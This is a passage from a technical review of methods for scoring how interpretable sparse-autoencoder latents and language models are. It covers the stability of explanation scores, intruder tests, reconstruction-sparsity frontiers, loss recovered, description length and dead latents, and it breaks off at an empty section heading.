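Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so its own wording might have been easy for it to follow. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

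Changing the explainer has a larger effect on the scores of individual latents, although the averages stay close. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.740 with Gemini Flash and 0.753 with GPT-4o-mini. The two explainers have roughly similar ability, so this experiment tests the choice of model more than its size.

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable of the four scores overall and conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change. The conclusion about fuzzing may be specific to their pipeline. Their average fuzzing scores were 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia and 0.51 to 0.53 on Apertus, where guessing gives 0.5. If nearly every latent scores close to chance, the ICC has few consistent differences between latents to detect. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores were much further from chance, so they could be more stable.

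### The draw of examples

The draw of examples should matter least, since all the passages come from the same corpus and all of them strongly activate the latent. Instead it was the largest source of variance for simulation and purity. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated this by treating each score as a sum of independent random effects:

$$s = \mu + \alpha_{\text{latent}} + \beta_{\text{corpus}} + \gamma_{\text{draw}} + \delta_{\text{explainer}} + \epsilon_{\text{architecture}}$$

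The last term stands for the design of the SAE. They compared three designs in a separate experiment and also estimated a share for the wording. For simulation on Pythia, they state that the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%, but their full breakdown gives 50% and 2%. In both sets of figures, the draw matters far more than the design. The percentages in the breakdown add up to about 100 without any share for lasting differences between latents, so they are best used to compare the choices with one another. They are also approximate, because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices.

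One latent in Pythia shows how large the effect can be. In all five draws, the explainer described it in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments or expressions. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanation hardly changed, the variation in simulation scores must come from the passages used for scoring. This may be partly because the printed simulation prompt calls for one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation may rest on far fewer numbers than in the original method.

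If the noise were independent from one latent to the next, it would mostly disappear from an average over 200 latents. The averages in this experiment did not settle down in that way:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
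| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

With 239 latents on Pythia and a typical spread of 0.3 between them, independent noise would move the average simulation score by about 0.02 from draw to draw, but the actual range is 0.65. The averages also rise and fall together on two unrelated models, so the latents within each draw must have shared something. One possibility is that the same random seed picked the same ranks out of the top 100 for every latent. Van der Ben and colleagues don't discuss the pattern, and describe average scores as stable across most conditions. If a shared seed is the cause, average scores could vary much less between draws in a pipeline that samples separately for each latent.

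Shifting every latent's score by the same amount between draws also lowers the ICC, even though the order of the latents stays the same. Suppose three latents score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on one draw, and −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 on the next. The order and the gaps are identical, but the ICC for these six scores is exactly 0. An ICC near zero therefore does not by itself show that the ranking of latents is random.

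A second measure in the study avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the latents. It takes the *k* highest-scoring latents under each of two conditions and computes the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. Dividing this by the value expected by chance, $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ latents, gives the lift. For simulation with *k* = 10, the lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the top ten latents from one draw were no more likely than any others to be in the top ten from the next. The top tens from two draws shared less than one latent on average. Between paraphrases, the lift for detection on Pythia was about 43, which means nine of the ten latents were the same. Changing the draw therefore shifted all the scores together and reordered the latents.

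The pool the passages come from matters even more. In the corpus experiment, which used each latent's ten strongest passages, the average simulation score for Pythia on the Pile was 0.705. With ten random passages from the strongest 100, the average over the five draws was 0.19. The two experiments used somewhat different sets of latents, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### The text

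Whether code makes Pythia look less interpretable depends on the score used. Across the four corpora, its average simulation score was lowest on GitHub code (0.567) and highest on the Pile (0.705). Its average detection score varied less, and was lowest on the Pile (0.655) and highest on code (0.688).

A latent can score differently on two corpora because it behaves differently on them, even if the measurement is sound. One Pythia latent got explanations about bacteria, diseases and infections on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and about computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores were between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that it tracks a broader idea of a virus or infection. Another latent got an explanation about products and services on the Pile (0.81) and one about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia (0.44). Either the latent does something different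 in encyclopedia articles, or the explainer misinterpreted ten unusual passages.

Specialised latents can't explain all of the instability, because it persists between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as similar collections of general web text. They conclude that part of the instability is noise caused by which passages a corpus happens to contain.

Stable scores can also be misleading. On the four corpora, one Apertus latent got explanations about headings and titles, physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements, and assembly code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82, even though these explanations have little in common. Someone who saw only one of the four results would probably think they knew what the latent responds to.

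The corpus also determines which latents get a score, because a latent that never fires on it has no passages to explain. Of the Pythia latents in the study, 258 fired on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages would have cut the Apertus sample by 51%. Paulo and colleagues saw the same problem with an SAE of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. In a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama, a large web corpus, 15% of the SAE's latents never fired, compared with 1% on the Pile, which was closer to its training data. Among the latents that did fire, the median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. So the median score can be similar on two corpora even when it covers different latents.

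### From unstable latents to a ranking of models

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether pipeline choices outweigh the differences between SAE designs. They did not test whether those choices change the ranking of subject models, and the answer to that question doesn't follow directly from theirs. The average score of model $M$ under pipeline $p$ can be written as

$$\bar s_{M,p} = \mu_M + c_p + d_{M,p} + \text{noise}$$

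Here $\mu_M$ is the model's average over all reasonable pipelines, $c_p$ is a shift that pipeline $p$ gives to every model, and $d_{M,p}$ is any further shift specific to model $M$. If researchers score models A and B with the same pipeline, the difference is

$$\bar s_{A,p} - \bar s_{B,p} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (d_{A,p} - d_{B,p}) + \text{noise}$$

Independent noise in the scores of single latents has less effect on the average as researchers score more latents, so a low ICC alone does not rule out a comparison of models. The shared shift $c_p$ cancels when one model's average is subtracted from another's, but the model-specific shifts remain however many latents are averaged.

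Across the five draws, each model's average simulation score varied by about 0.6, but most of that shift cancelled out when the models were compared on the same draw, where Pythia's lead over Apertus ranged only from −0.004 to 0.068. Comparing scores from different draws would have been very misleading, since Apertus scored 0.459 on the third draw and Pythia scored 0.206 on the first.

Other choices affected the two models differently. When van der Ben and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, simulation scores fell for Apertus but hardly changed for Pythia. A researcher who prefers short explanations would therefore unintentionally make Apertus look worse relative to Pythia.

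Whether Pythia or Apertus has the higher average depends on the score. On the Pile, Pythia leads on simulation, by 0.705 to 0.532, while Apertus leads on detection, by 0.694 to 0.655. The SAE design can also reverse the order within a single score. With the main SAE design, Pythia leads on simulation by 0.682 to 0.508, but with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, Apertus leads by 0.675 to 0.602. These results don't establish which model is more interpretable, because the SAEs on the two models also differ in dictionary size and training. But they show that a ranking can depend on choices that many papers would make without comment.

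The choice of corpus could be the most serious problem when the models were trained on different kinds of text. Suppose model A learned from web pages and model B mostly from source code, and researchers score both on web pages. Many of B's latents for programming constructs never fire, so they drop out of the sample. Others fire only on odd fragments, such as a line of code quoted in a forum post, and get vague explanations. B's average score then measures its interpretability on text it rarely saw in training. A would have the same disadvantage on a corpus of code. If each model scored 0.75 on its own kind of text and 0.65 on the other's, the ranking would reverse with the corpus, with a gap of 0.10 each way. Scoring more latents would make the gap look more certain without correcting for the choice of corpus.

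Paulo and colleagues' scores show a mild form of this imbalance. They used RedPajama both to train their SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and to score latents from Llama and Gemma. Others had trained the Gemma SAEs, on data closer to the Pile. The median detection score was 0.83 for the Llama SAE and 0.74 for the Gemma SAE. Scoring on the Pile instead raised the Gemma score by only 0.02, so the choice of text probably explains little of this gap. It could explain more for models whose training data have less in common.

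Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring under several draws and treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. This test is sensible for picking out particular latents, but it measures the wrong quantity for ranking models. The five draws fail it on simulation, although the gap between the two models barely changed. A pipeline could also pass the test for each model separately and still be biased towards one of them. It is more relevant to check whether the gap between the models persists when the corpus, explainer or scorer changes.

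### Scoring without an explanation

One response to these problems is to score latents without an explainer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can summarise it in a sentence, as long as a person can look at examples and intuitively tell which other passages would activate it. They propose two scores based on this idea.

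The first, intruder detection, is a game of finding the odd one out:

1. Divide the latent's activations into ten groups by strength, and pick one group at random.
2. Take four passages of 32 tokens from that group, and highlight the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one, and highlight a similar number of random tokens in it.
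4. Show the judge all five passages and ask which one is the intruder.

The latent's score is the share of rounds in which the judge finds the intruder, averaged over the ten groups. Guessing gives 20%.

Paulo and Belrose ran the intruder test on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, and served as the human judges. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents, and below 30% on only one in seven.

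Language models agreed fairly well with people on intruder detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. On the same latents, the human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. The comparison favours intruder detection, because the human and the language model were doing the same task. Still, 0.84 is close to the correlation of 0.87 between the two people, which came from a smaller test with 40 latents and only three to five rounds for each. The people also tended to score higher than the language models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns too obscure for a person to notice.

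The second score, example embedding, replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It takes a set of activating passages, with vectors $e_i^+$, and a set of non-activating ones, with vectors $e_i^-$. It then takes one more activating passage, $q^+$, and measures whether this lies closer to the first set:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right)$$

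If $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the activating passages and 0.4 to the non-activating ones, $\Delta_+$ is 0.2. A matching quantity, $\Delta_-$, measures whether a new non-activating passage is closer to the non-activating set. Repeating this with many passages gives an AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

This takes very little compute, since the embedding model has only 22 million parameters, but the results were weak. Even for the strongest activations, the AUC was only between 0.64 and 0.70. The correlation with human intruder scores was 0.48, about the same as for detection. Paulo and Belrose think the embedding model mostly captures the topic of the whole passage and misses which tokens are highlighted. A latent that fires on a particular word in many different contexts would then score badly, even if the pattern is obvious to a person.

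Both methods remove the choice of explainer and the wording of its prompt, but they still need a judge. Intruder scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash correlated with the human scores at 0.84 and 0.83, compared with 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 8B model found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that hardly any of these latents were interpretable. As with explanation scores, using a strong enough judge seems to matter more than which strong judge is used.

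Scores also depend on the mix of strong and weak activations in the sample. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy could be up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest. They also ran a version of the intruder test in which all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different strength group. Llama 70B found a weak intruder among strong passages 51% of the time, but a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that for many latents, strong and weak activations don't look alike.

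The intruders are passages that activate other latents in the same SAE, which would further complicate comparing models this way. If nearly all of a model's latents concern source code, the intruders will tend to be code too, and will be harder to spot than a recipe among four lines of Python. A specialised model could therefore score lower than a general one even if its latents were just as clear. Drawing the intruders for both models from one shared pool would reduce this effect, but would again require choosing which text to use.

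## Reconstruction and sparsity as a measure of the model

Reconstruction scores measure the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, which explanation scores leave out. They require only the subject model, an SAE and some text, with no explainer, scorer or prompt, so they seem like a more objective way to compare two models.

### Three measures

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a very simple guess, which is to predict the average activation $\bar x$ at every token:

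$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|_2^2}$$

An SAE scores 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right, which they call normalised mean squared error, so an error of 0.2 corresponds to an explained variance of 0.8.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, divide the error by $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2$ without subtracting the average activation, which counts reconstruction of the part that all activations share toward the SAE's score. If the squared length of the average activation is nine times the variance around it, an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0 with the formula above and 90% with theirs, although both measures are called explained variance.

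Loss recovered measures what the error does to the subject model's predictions. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and its unit is the nat. Karvonen and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it.

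Explained variance and the increase in the model's loss can disagree as measures of reconstruction. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but later layers may depend on directions with little variance. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did, even at the same L0 and reconstruction error.

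Either measure can be made to look better by letting more latents fire. The reconstruction-sparsity frontier takes this into account by giving the best result at each L0. For SAEs with $n$ latents it is

$$F_n(k) = \max_{\mathrm{SAE}\,:\;L_0 \le k} \mathrm{EV}$$

Researchers can't search all possible SAEs, so they train a series and draw a curve through the best ones. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs at six sparsity levels, with L0 from about 20 to about 640, for each of three dictionary sizes.

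### Why a better frontier might mean a more interpretable model

Suppose sparse autoencoders need 30 active latents per token to explain 90% of the variance in model A's activations and 100 to do the same for model B. To learn what the model represents at a token, someone would have to read 30 descriptions for A and 100 for B.

This assumes that a person can read the descriptions one at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call this property independent additivity, which is similar to the decomposability described earlier. Without it, the reader would have to consider combinations of latents, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents has hundreds of millions of pairs alone. An ordinary SAE's reconstruction has this property because the decoder adds up one vector per active latent, so the effort of reading an activation grows in proportion to L0.

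If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, the frontier between reconstruction and sparsity might reflect how many features the model itself combines at each token. The activations of a model that combines only a few should be easier to reconstruct from a few latents than those of a model that combines many.

Even within one model, though, a better frontier doesn't always mean better latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the frontier than other designs but scored best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics. One reason is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the starts-with-S direction to the "short" latent and keeping the starts-with-S latent silent. This lowers L0 without changing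 the reconstruction, but it gives the starts-with-S latent an exception that its description wouldn't lead a reader to expect.

The best L0 also depends on what the latents are for. When Gao and colleagues increased L0, descriptions based on token patterns got worse, but individual latents tracked known concepts such as sentiment better, up to a point. A frontier shows the trade-off between L0 and error, but not which L0 gives the most understandable latents.

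### The same loss recovered can hide different damage

Comparing models adds a more basic problem, which is that the percentages have different denominators. Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Loss with zeros | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Loss with the SAE | 3.35 | 3.51 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 94% |
| Loss added by the SAE | 0.35 nats | 0.21 nats |

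Model A scores higher than model B on loss recovered, even though its SAE degrades its predictions more. The SAE lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 30% in A and by 19% in B. A scores higher because replacing the activations with zeros adds 7 nats to its loss and only 3.5 to B's, so each nat of loss that the SAE adds lowers A's score half as much as B's.

How much a model's loss rises when its activations are replaced with zeros has little to do with how interpretable the model is. Gao and colleagues object to this baseline even for a single model, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that a very poor reconstruction can still score well. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

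A less disruptive baseline replaces each activation with the average one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a post about SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, reports loss recovered against both baselines. The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of two models. If the average activation gave a loss of 7.0 in model A and 6.5 in model B, loss recovered would be 91% for A and 93% for B.

Reporting the added loss in nats per token removes the need for a baseline, but the comparison works only if both models tokenize text the same way. If A's tokens averaged 5 characters and B's averaged 2.5, the SAEs would add 0.070 nats per character to A and 0.084 to B, and A would again score better.

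The same increase in loss can also matter more at one level of loss than at another. A with its SAE has a loss of 3.35, which is lower than B's with its SAE and almost as low as B's without one. Reducing loss by the last few tenths of a nat usually takes the most compute in training, so the SAE on A may be losing subtle abilities that B never had. The compute-equivalent measure that Gao and colleagues prefer accounts for this. To use it on both A and B, a researcher would need to know what loss each kind of model reaches with different amounts of compute.

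### Explained variance depends on the shape of the activations

Explained variance has a similar problem because it depends on how a model's variance is distributed. If 90% of the variance lies along a single direction, an SAE that reconstructs that direction perfectly and explains half of the rest scores 95%. In a second model with no dominant direction, the SAE might explain 80%. The first model scores higher, although its SAE misses half of the variance outside the dominant direction and the second model's SAE misses only a fifth of the total.

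In general, if a share $p$ of the variance lies in directions that are trivial to rebuild, and the SAE explains a share $r$ of the remainder, then

$$\mathrm{EV} = p + (1-p)\,r$$

With $p = 0.9$, an SAE that learned only the dominant direction would score 90%. Such a direction can come from an outlier dimension, an entry of the activation that takes far larger values than the others. The SAE can cover it with only one or two latents that fire on most tokens.

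Rescaling the activations helps with some versions of this problem. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its entries and then scale it to length 1, so a few tokens with very large activations can't dominate the average error. But if the activations of all tokens vary mainly along the same direction, they still will after rescaling.

An outlier dimension is an extreme case of low effective dimensionality, which means that the activations vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have entries. One common measure is the participation ratio,

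$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If the variance is equal in all 512 directions of a model like Pythia-70M, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 512. If one direction has 90% of it and the others share the remainder equally, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about 1.2.

In real models, variance can be spread very unevenly across dimensions. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) measured the activations of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of each text. Out of more than 2,000 dimensions, the top 200 principal components held 75.6% of the variance and the top 400 held 88.4%. An SAE could copy the top 200 components by giving each one two latents, one for positive values and one for negative. It would then explain about 76% of the variance at an L0 of 200 without having found any sparse structure. A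 model with lower effective dimensionality would need fewer components to reach the same figure, so it would have a better frontier in this range of L0, whether or not anyone could interpret the components.

The width of the activations also affects how much variance an SAE can explain at a given L0. Suppose the activations were pure noise, equally strong in every direction, and the SAE had two latents per dimension, one for each sign. If only the 32 strongest latents fired, they would explain about 32% of the variance at a width of 512 but only about 6% at a width of 5,120, because they would cover one dimension in 16 in the narrow model and one in 160 in the wide one. Real activations have structure, so the gap between two real models could be quite different, but the same L0 is a much tighter limit for a wide model.

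Yao and colleagues used 16,384 latents for each of eight models with widths from 512 to 5,120, so the expansion factor ranged from 32 for the narrowest model to 3.2 for the widest. This variation does not undermine their main comparison, which is between SAE designs on the same model, but it would make a ranking of the eight models hard to interpret.

Yao and colleagues do draw one conclusion from a difference in explained variance between kinds of activations. In T5-small, a translation-style model, explained variance was 0.97 in the half that reads the input and 0.74 in the half that writes the output. They take this to indicate that understanding an input is relatively regular, while generating text is more complex.

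Their other measurements suggest another explanation. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.98 in the reading half and 0.97 in the writing half. The reconstructions also had nearly the right length. For two vectors of equal length, the squared error is $2(1-\cos\theta)$ times the squared length, so it was roughly 4% of the squared length in the reading half and 6% in the writing half. The gap between the halves is therefore about 2 percentage points when error is measured against the whole activation, rather than 23.

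Both sets of numbers can be right if the activations in the writing half share a large common component. The average activation would have to account for roughly three quarters of their squared length, which would leave little variation to compare the error with. This is only an estimate, because an average of cosines weights tokens differently from explained variance. The SAE does explain less of the variation in the writing half, but that could be because the variation is small relative to the common component rather than because it is more complex.

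### Larger subject models need larger SAEs

The frontier also depends on the dictionary size $n$. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error $L$ of SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The Greek letters are constants estimated from the trained SAEs. At $k = 32$, their values reduce the formula to about

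$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks by only about 11% each time the dictionary doubles in size. The second sets a minimum error that adding latents can't reduce. The formula gives an error of about 0.42 with 131,072 latents and about 0.30 with 16 million, or an explained variance of 70%. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the minimum only to about 0.18.

Gao and colleagues' finding that larger subject models need larger dictionaries comes from a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, with $k$ fixed at 32. The larger models also had a worse exponent, so each doubling of the dictionary produced a smaller improvement.

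A small change in the exponent greatly changes the number of latents needed to reduce the error. With an exponent of 0.163, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. If a larger model had an exponent of 0.12 (an invented value), it would take about 320 times as many. Giving both models the same expansion factor would not make up for this difference, because the dictionary would grow only in proportion to the width. Training would also take longer. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so a dictionary 70 times larger needs about 16 times as many tokens.

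These results could mean that larger models are less interpretable, or that they know more. Gao and colleagues expected a model with GPT-4's broad abilities to require a large number of sparse features. If a larger model has separate features for thousands of chemical compounds that a smaller one can't tell apart, it needs a larger dictionary even if each feature is perfectly clear. Comparing the two models at a fixed dictionary size would penalize the larger one for knowing more.

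The floor is just as ambiguous. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines what this remaining error consists of. Gao and colleagues suggest that it could come from structure that SAEs don't capture, or from unstructured noise, which would be almost impossible to compress with more latents. The distinction matters when comparing models because both kinds of error lower the frontier by the same amount, but only the missed structure contains anything a person would want to understand.

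Some of the difference between two models' frontiers could come from the text that researchers ran through them. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific papers' abstracts, where a single vector represents each abstract. The scaling exponents were slightly higher for machine-learning papers than for astrophysics papers.

### When the SAE improves the model's predictions

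All of these measures assume that better reconstruction preserves more of the model's performance and that perfect reconstruction is the best possible result. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a case where this isn't true.

The models studied were diffusion language models, which start with partly or fully masked text and fill in the masked tokens over several steps, using the text on both sides. An ordinary, autoregressive model instead predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model's training loss covers only the masked tokens, and the masking rate varies at random.

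Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They matched the conditions fairly closely, with about 16,000 latents, 150 million training tokens from the same corpus, and six layers per model. For each SAE they reported the change in loss from inserting it:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

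Inserting an SAE generally raised the loss in the autoregressive models, but lowered it in early layers of the diffusion models when few latents were active. As L0 increased, the explained variance rose and the change in loss generally moved towards zero. At those early layers, the sparser SAEs were therefore worse at reconstructing the activation but better for the model's predictions.

When inserting an SAE lowers a model's loss, loss recovered can rank a less accurate SAE above a more accurate one. Suppose a diffusion model has a normal loss of 2.0 and a loss of 8.0 when the activations are replaced with zeros. An SAE that lowers the loss to 1.90 recovers 101.7%, while a more accurate SAE that leaves it at 1.98 recovers 100.3%. Perhaps the sparse bottleneck removes variation in the early activations that interferes with filling in the masks. If so, a score above 100% would mean that the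 SAE had changed the computation in a helpful way, not that it had described it unusually well.

Even when the loss goes up, an increase of one nat means something different in the two kinds of model, because an autoregressive model always sees all the earlier text, while a diffusion model might have to fill in one missing word or nearly all of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also trained one set of SAEs on activations at masked positions and another on those at visible ones, a choice that doesn't exist for the autoregressive models. A frontier based on the loss can't show whether Dream is more interpretable than Qwen, because its vertical axis measures performance on two different tasks.

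Models that share an objective and a starting point are easier to compare. Wang, Jiang and colleagues inserted an SAE trained on the base version of Dream into the instruction-tuned version, and it worked almost as well as one trained on the tuned version, except at layer 27, the deepest they tested, where it added much more to the loss. Sharing an SAE gives the two versions the same dictionary, although at that layer it fits one version better than the other.

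### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a way to account for the dictionary size. They treat an SAE as a method of compression and ask how many bits it would take to send someone the activations within a fixed error. For every active latent, the sender has to say which one it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits for a dictionary of $D$ latents, and how strongly it fires, which takes some number of bits $B$. An approximate upper limit on the description length per token is then

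$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Suppose two SAEs have the same reconstruction error, and each active latent's value takes 8 bits to encode. An SAE with 32 active latents out of 32,768 needs another 15 bits to identify each one, for a total of 32 × (8 + 15) = 736 bits. An SAE with 36 active latents out of 4,096 needs only 12 bits to identify each one, for a total of 36 × (8 + 12) = 720 bits. The second code is shorter even though it is less sparse, but a comparison by L0 alone would rank the first SAE higher.

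Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, encoding an activation with the SAE takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 entries directly. They admit that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

They also consider the limiting case from earlier, an SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation. For 128-token texts, they give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the ordinary SAE's, so this SAE ranks worse by description length, although it would rank as perfect on the frontier.

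The same reasoning applies to smaller cases of overspecialised latents. Suppose an activation can contain two independent features, such as "French" and "food", each present 10% of the time. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents, for French only, food only, and French food. With three latents, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, because only one latent fires when both features are present. But if the sender uses the most efficient code for when each latent fires, the description gets slightly longer, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. The separate latent for French food would shorten the description if the two features nearly always appeared together. Adding a combined latent therefore always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

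The experimental support comes from images rather than language. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared those with about the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like entire digits, and the least sparse ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share, and most people would probably describe a digit by its strokes too.

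Description length is a better way to choose among SAEs for one model, but it doesn't remove the differences between models. The SAEs must be compared at equal error, and the earlier examples show that 95% explained variance can mean very different things in two models. The number of bits per value, $B$, also depends on the model, because Ayonrinde and colleagues set it by storing the values less and less precisely until the error becomes too large. If the code with 36 active latents needed 9 bits per value instead of 8, it would take 756 bits and be longer than the one that takes 736.

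Ayonrinde and colleagues also leave the dictionary itself out of the formula, because the sender transmits the decoder only once and the bits this adds per token are negligible over a large dataset. It is less clear that a human reader can ignore the dictionary's size. Someone using the dictionary of 32,768 latents has eight times as many descriptions to check and learn as someone using the one with 4,096, even if each activation takes a similar number of bits.

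Finally, a description can be short because the model represents very little. If a model had GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and its activation depended only on the current token, naming that token would specify the activation exactly, in at most 16 bits. This description would be much shorter than any of the SAE codes above, because the model has learned nothing about context.

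## Dead and dense latents

A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. Dead latents have a frequency at or near zero, and dense latents fire on a large share of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues record firing frequencies in their benchmark because dead latents waste the SAE's capacity and dense ones tend to be harder to interpret. If half the latents are dead in an SAE on model B and only a tenth are dead in an SAE on model A, that difference alone does not show that B is harder to decompose.

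### How much text it takes to call a latent dead

No finite sample can prove that a latent never fires. If a latent fires with probability $p$ on each token, independently of the others, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has a 61% chance of not firing in 500,000 tokens, a 37% chance in one million, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance in ten million.

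In real text the firings are not independent, so these chances are too low. Suppose a latent for a rare topic fires 100 times in one document and then not again for 100 million tokens. Its frequency is also one in a million, but a sample of ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of missing that document.

Researchers also use very different thresholds for calling a latent dead. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens without firing. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses 500,000 tokens. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses 1,000 training steps, which would be about 4 million tokens with batches of 4,096 tokens but 131 million with the batches that Gao and colleagues used. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*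 uses a full pass through the training data.

Many latents counted as "dead" over a short window do fire, but rarely. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to show up in the window.

### Why latents die

Training changes a latent's weights only through tokens on which the latent fires. If its value is zero, a small change to its encoder weights usually leaves the value at zero, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. A latent that is zero on every token therefore tends to stay that way. With TopK, the same happens to a latent that is never among the *k* largest.

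Initialisation affects how many latents die. Gao and colleagues start each latent with parallel encoder and decoder directions, so that the direction it detects in the input is also the one it adds to the reconstruction. If the two directions were chosen independently at random, a firing latent would add a vector unrelated to the input, and training would probably begin by making it stop firing. In their tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the latents died without parallel directions or any other remedy.

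The learning rate also affects how many latents die. Braun and colleagues found that higher learning rates left fewer live latents for the same effect on the subject model's loss. Gao and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate late in training.

When an SAE allows fewer latents to be active at a time, each latent has fewer chances to fire. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, BGE and Gemini, which each turn a text into a single vector. On Gemini's vectors, 29% of the latents were dead with 64 active at a time, 14% with 128, and 4% with 256.

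### Bringing latents back

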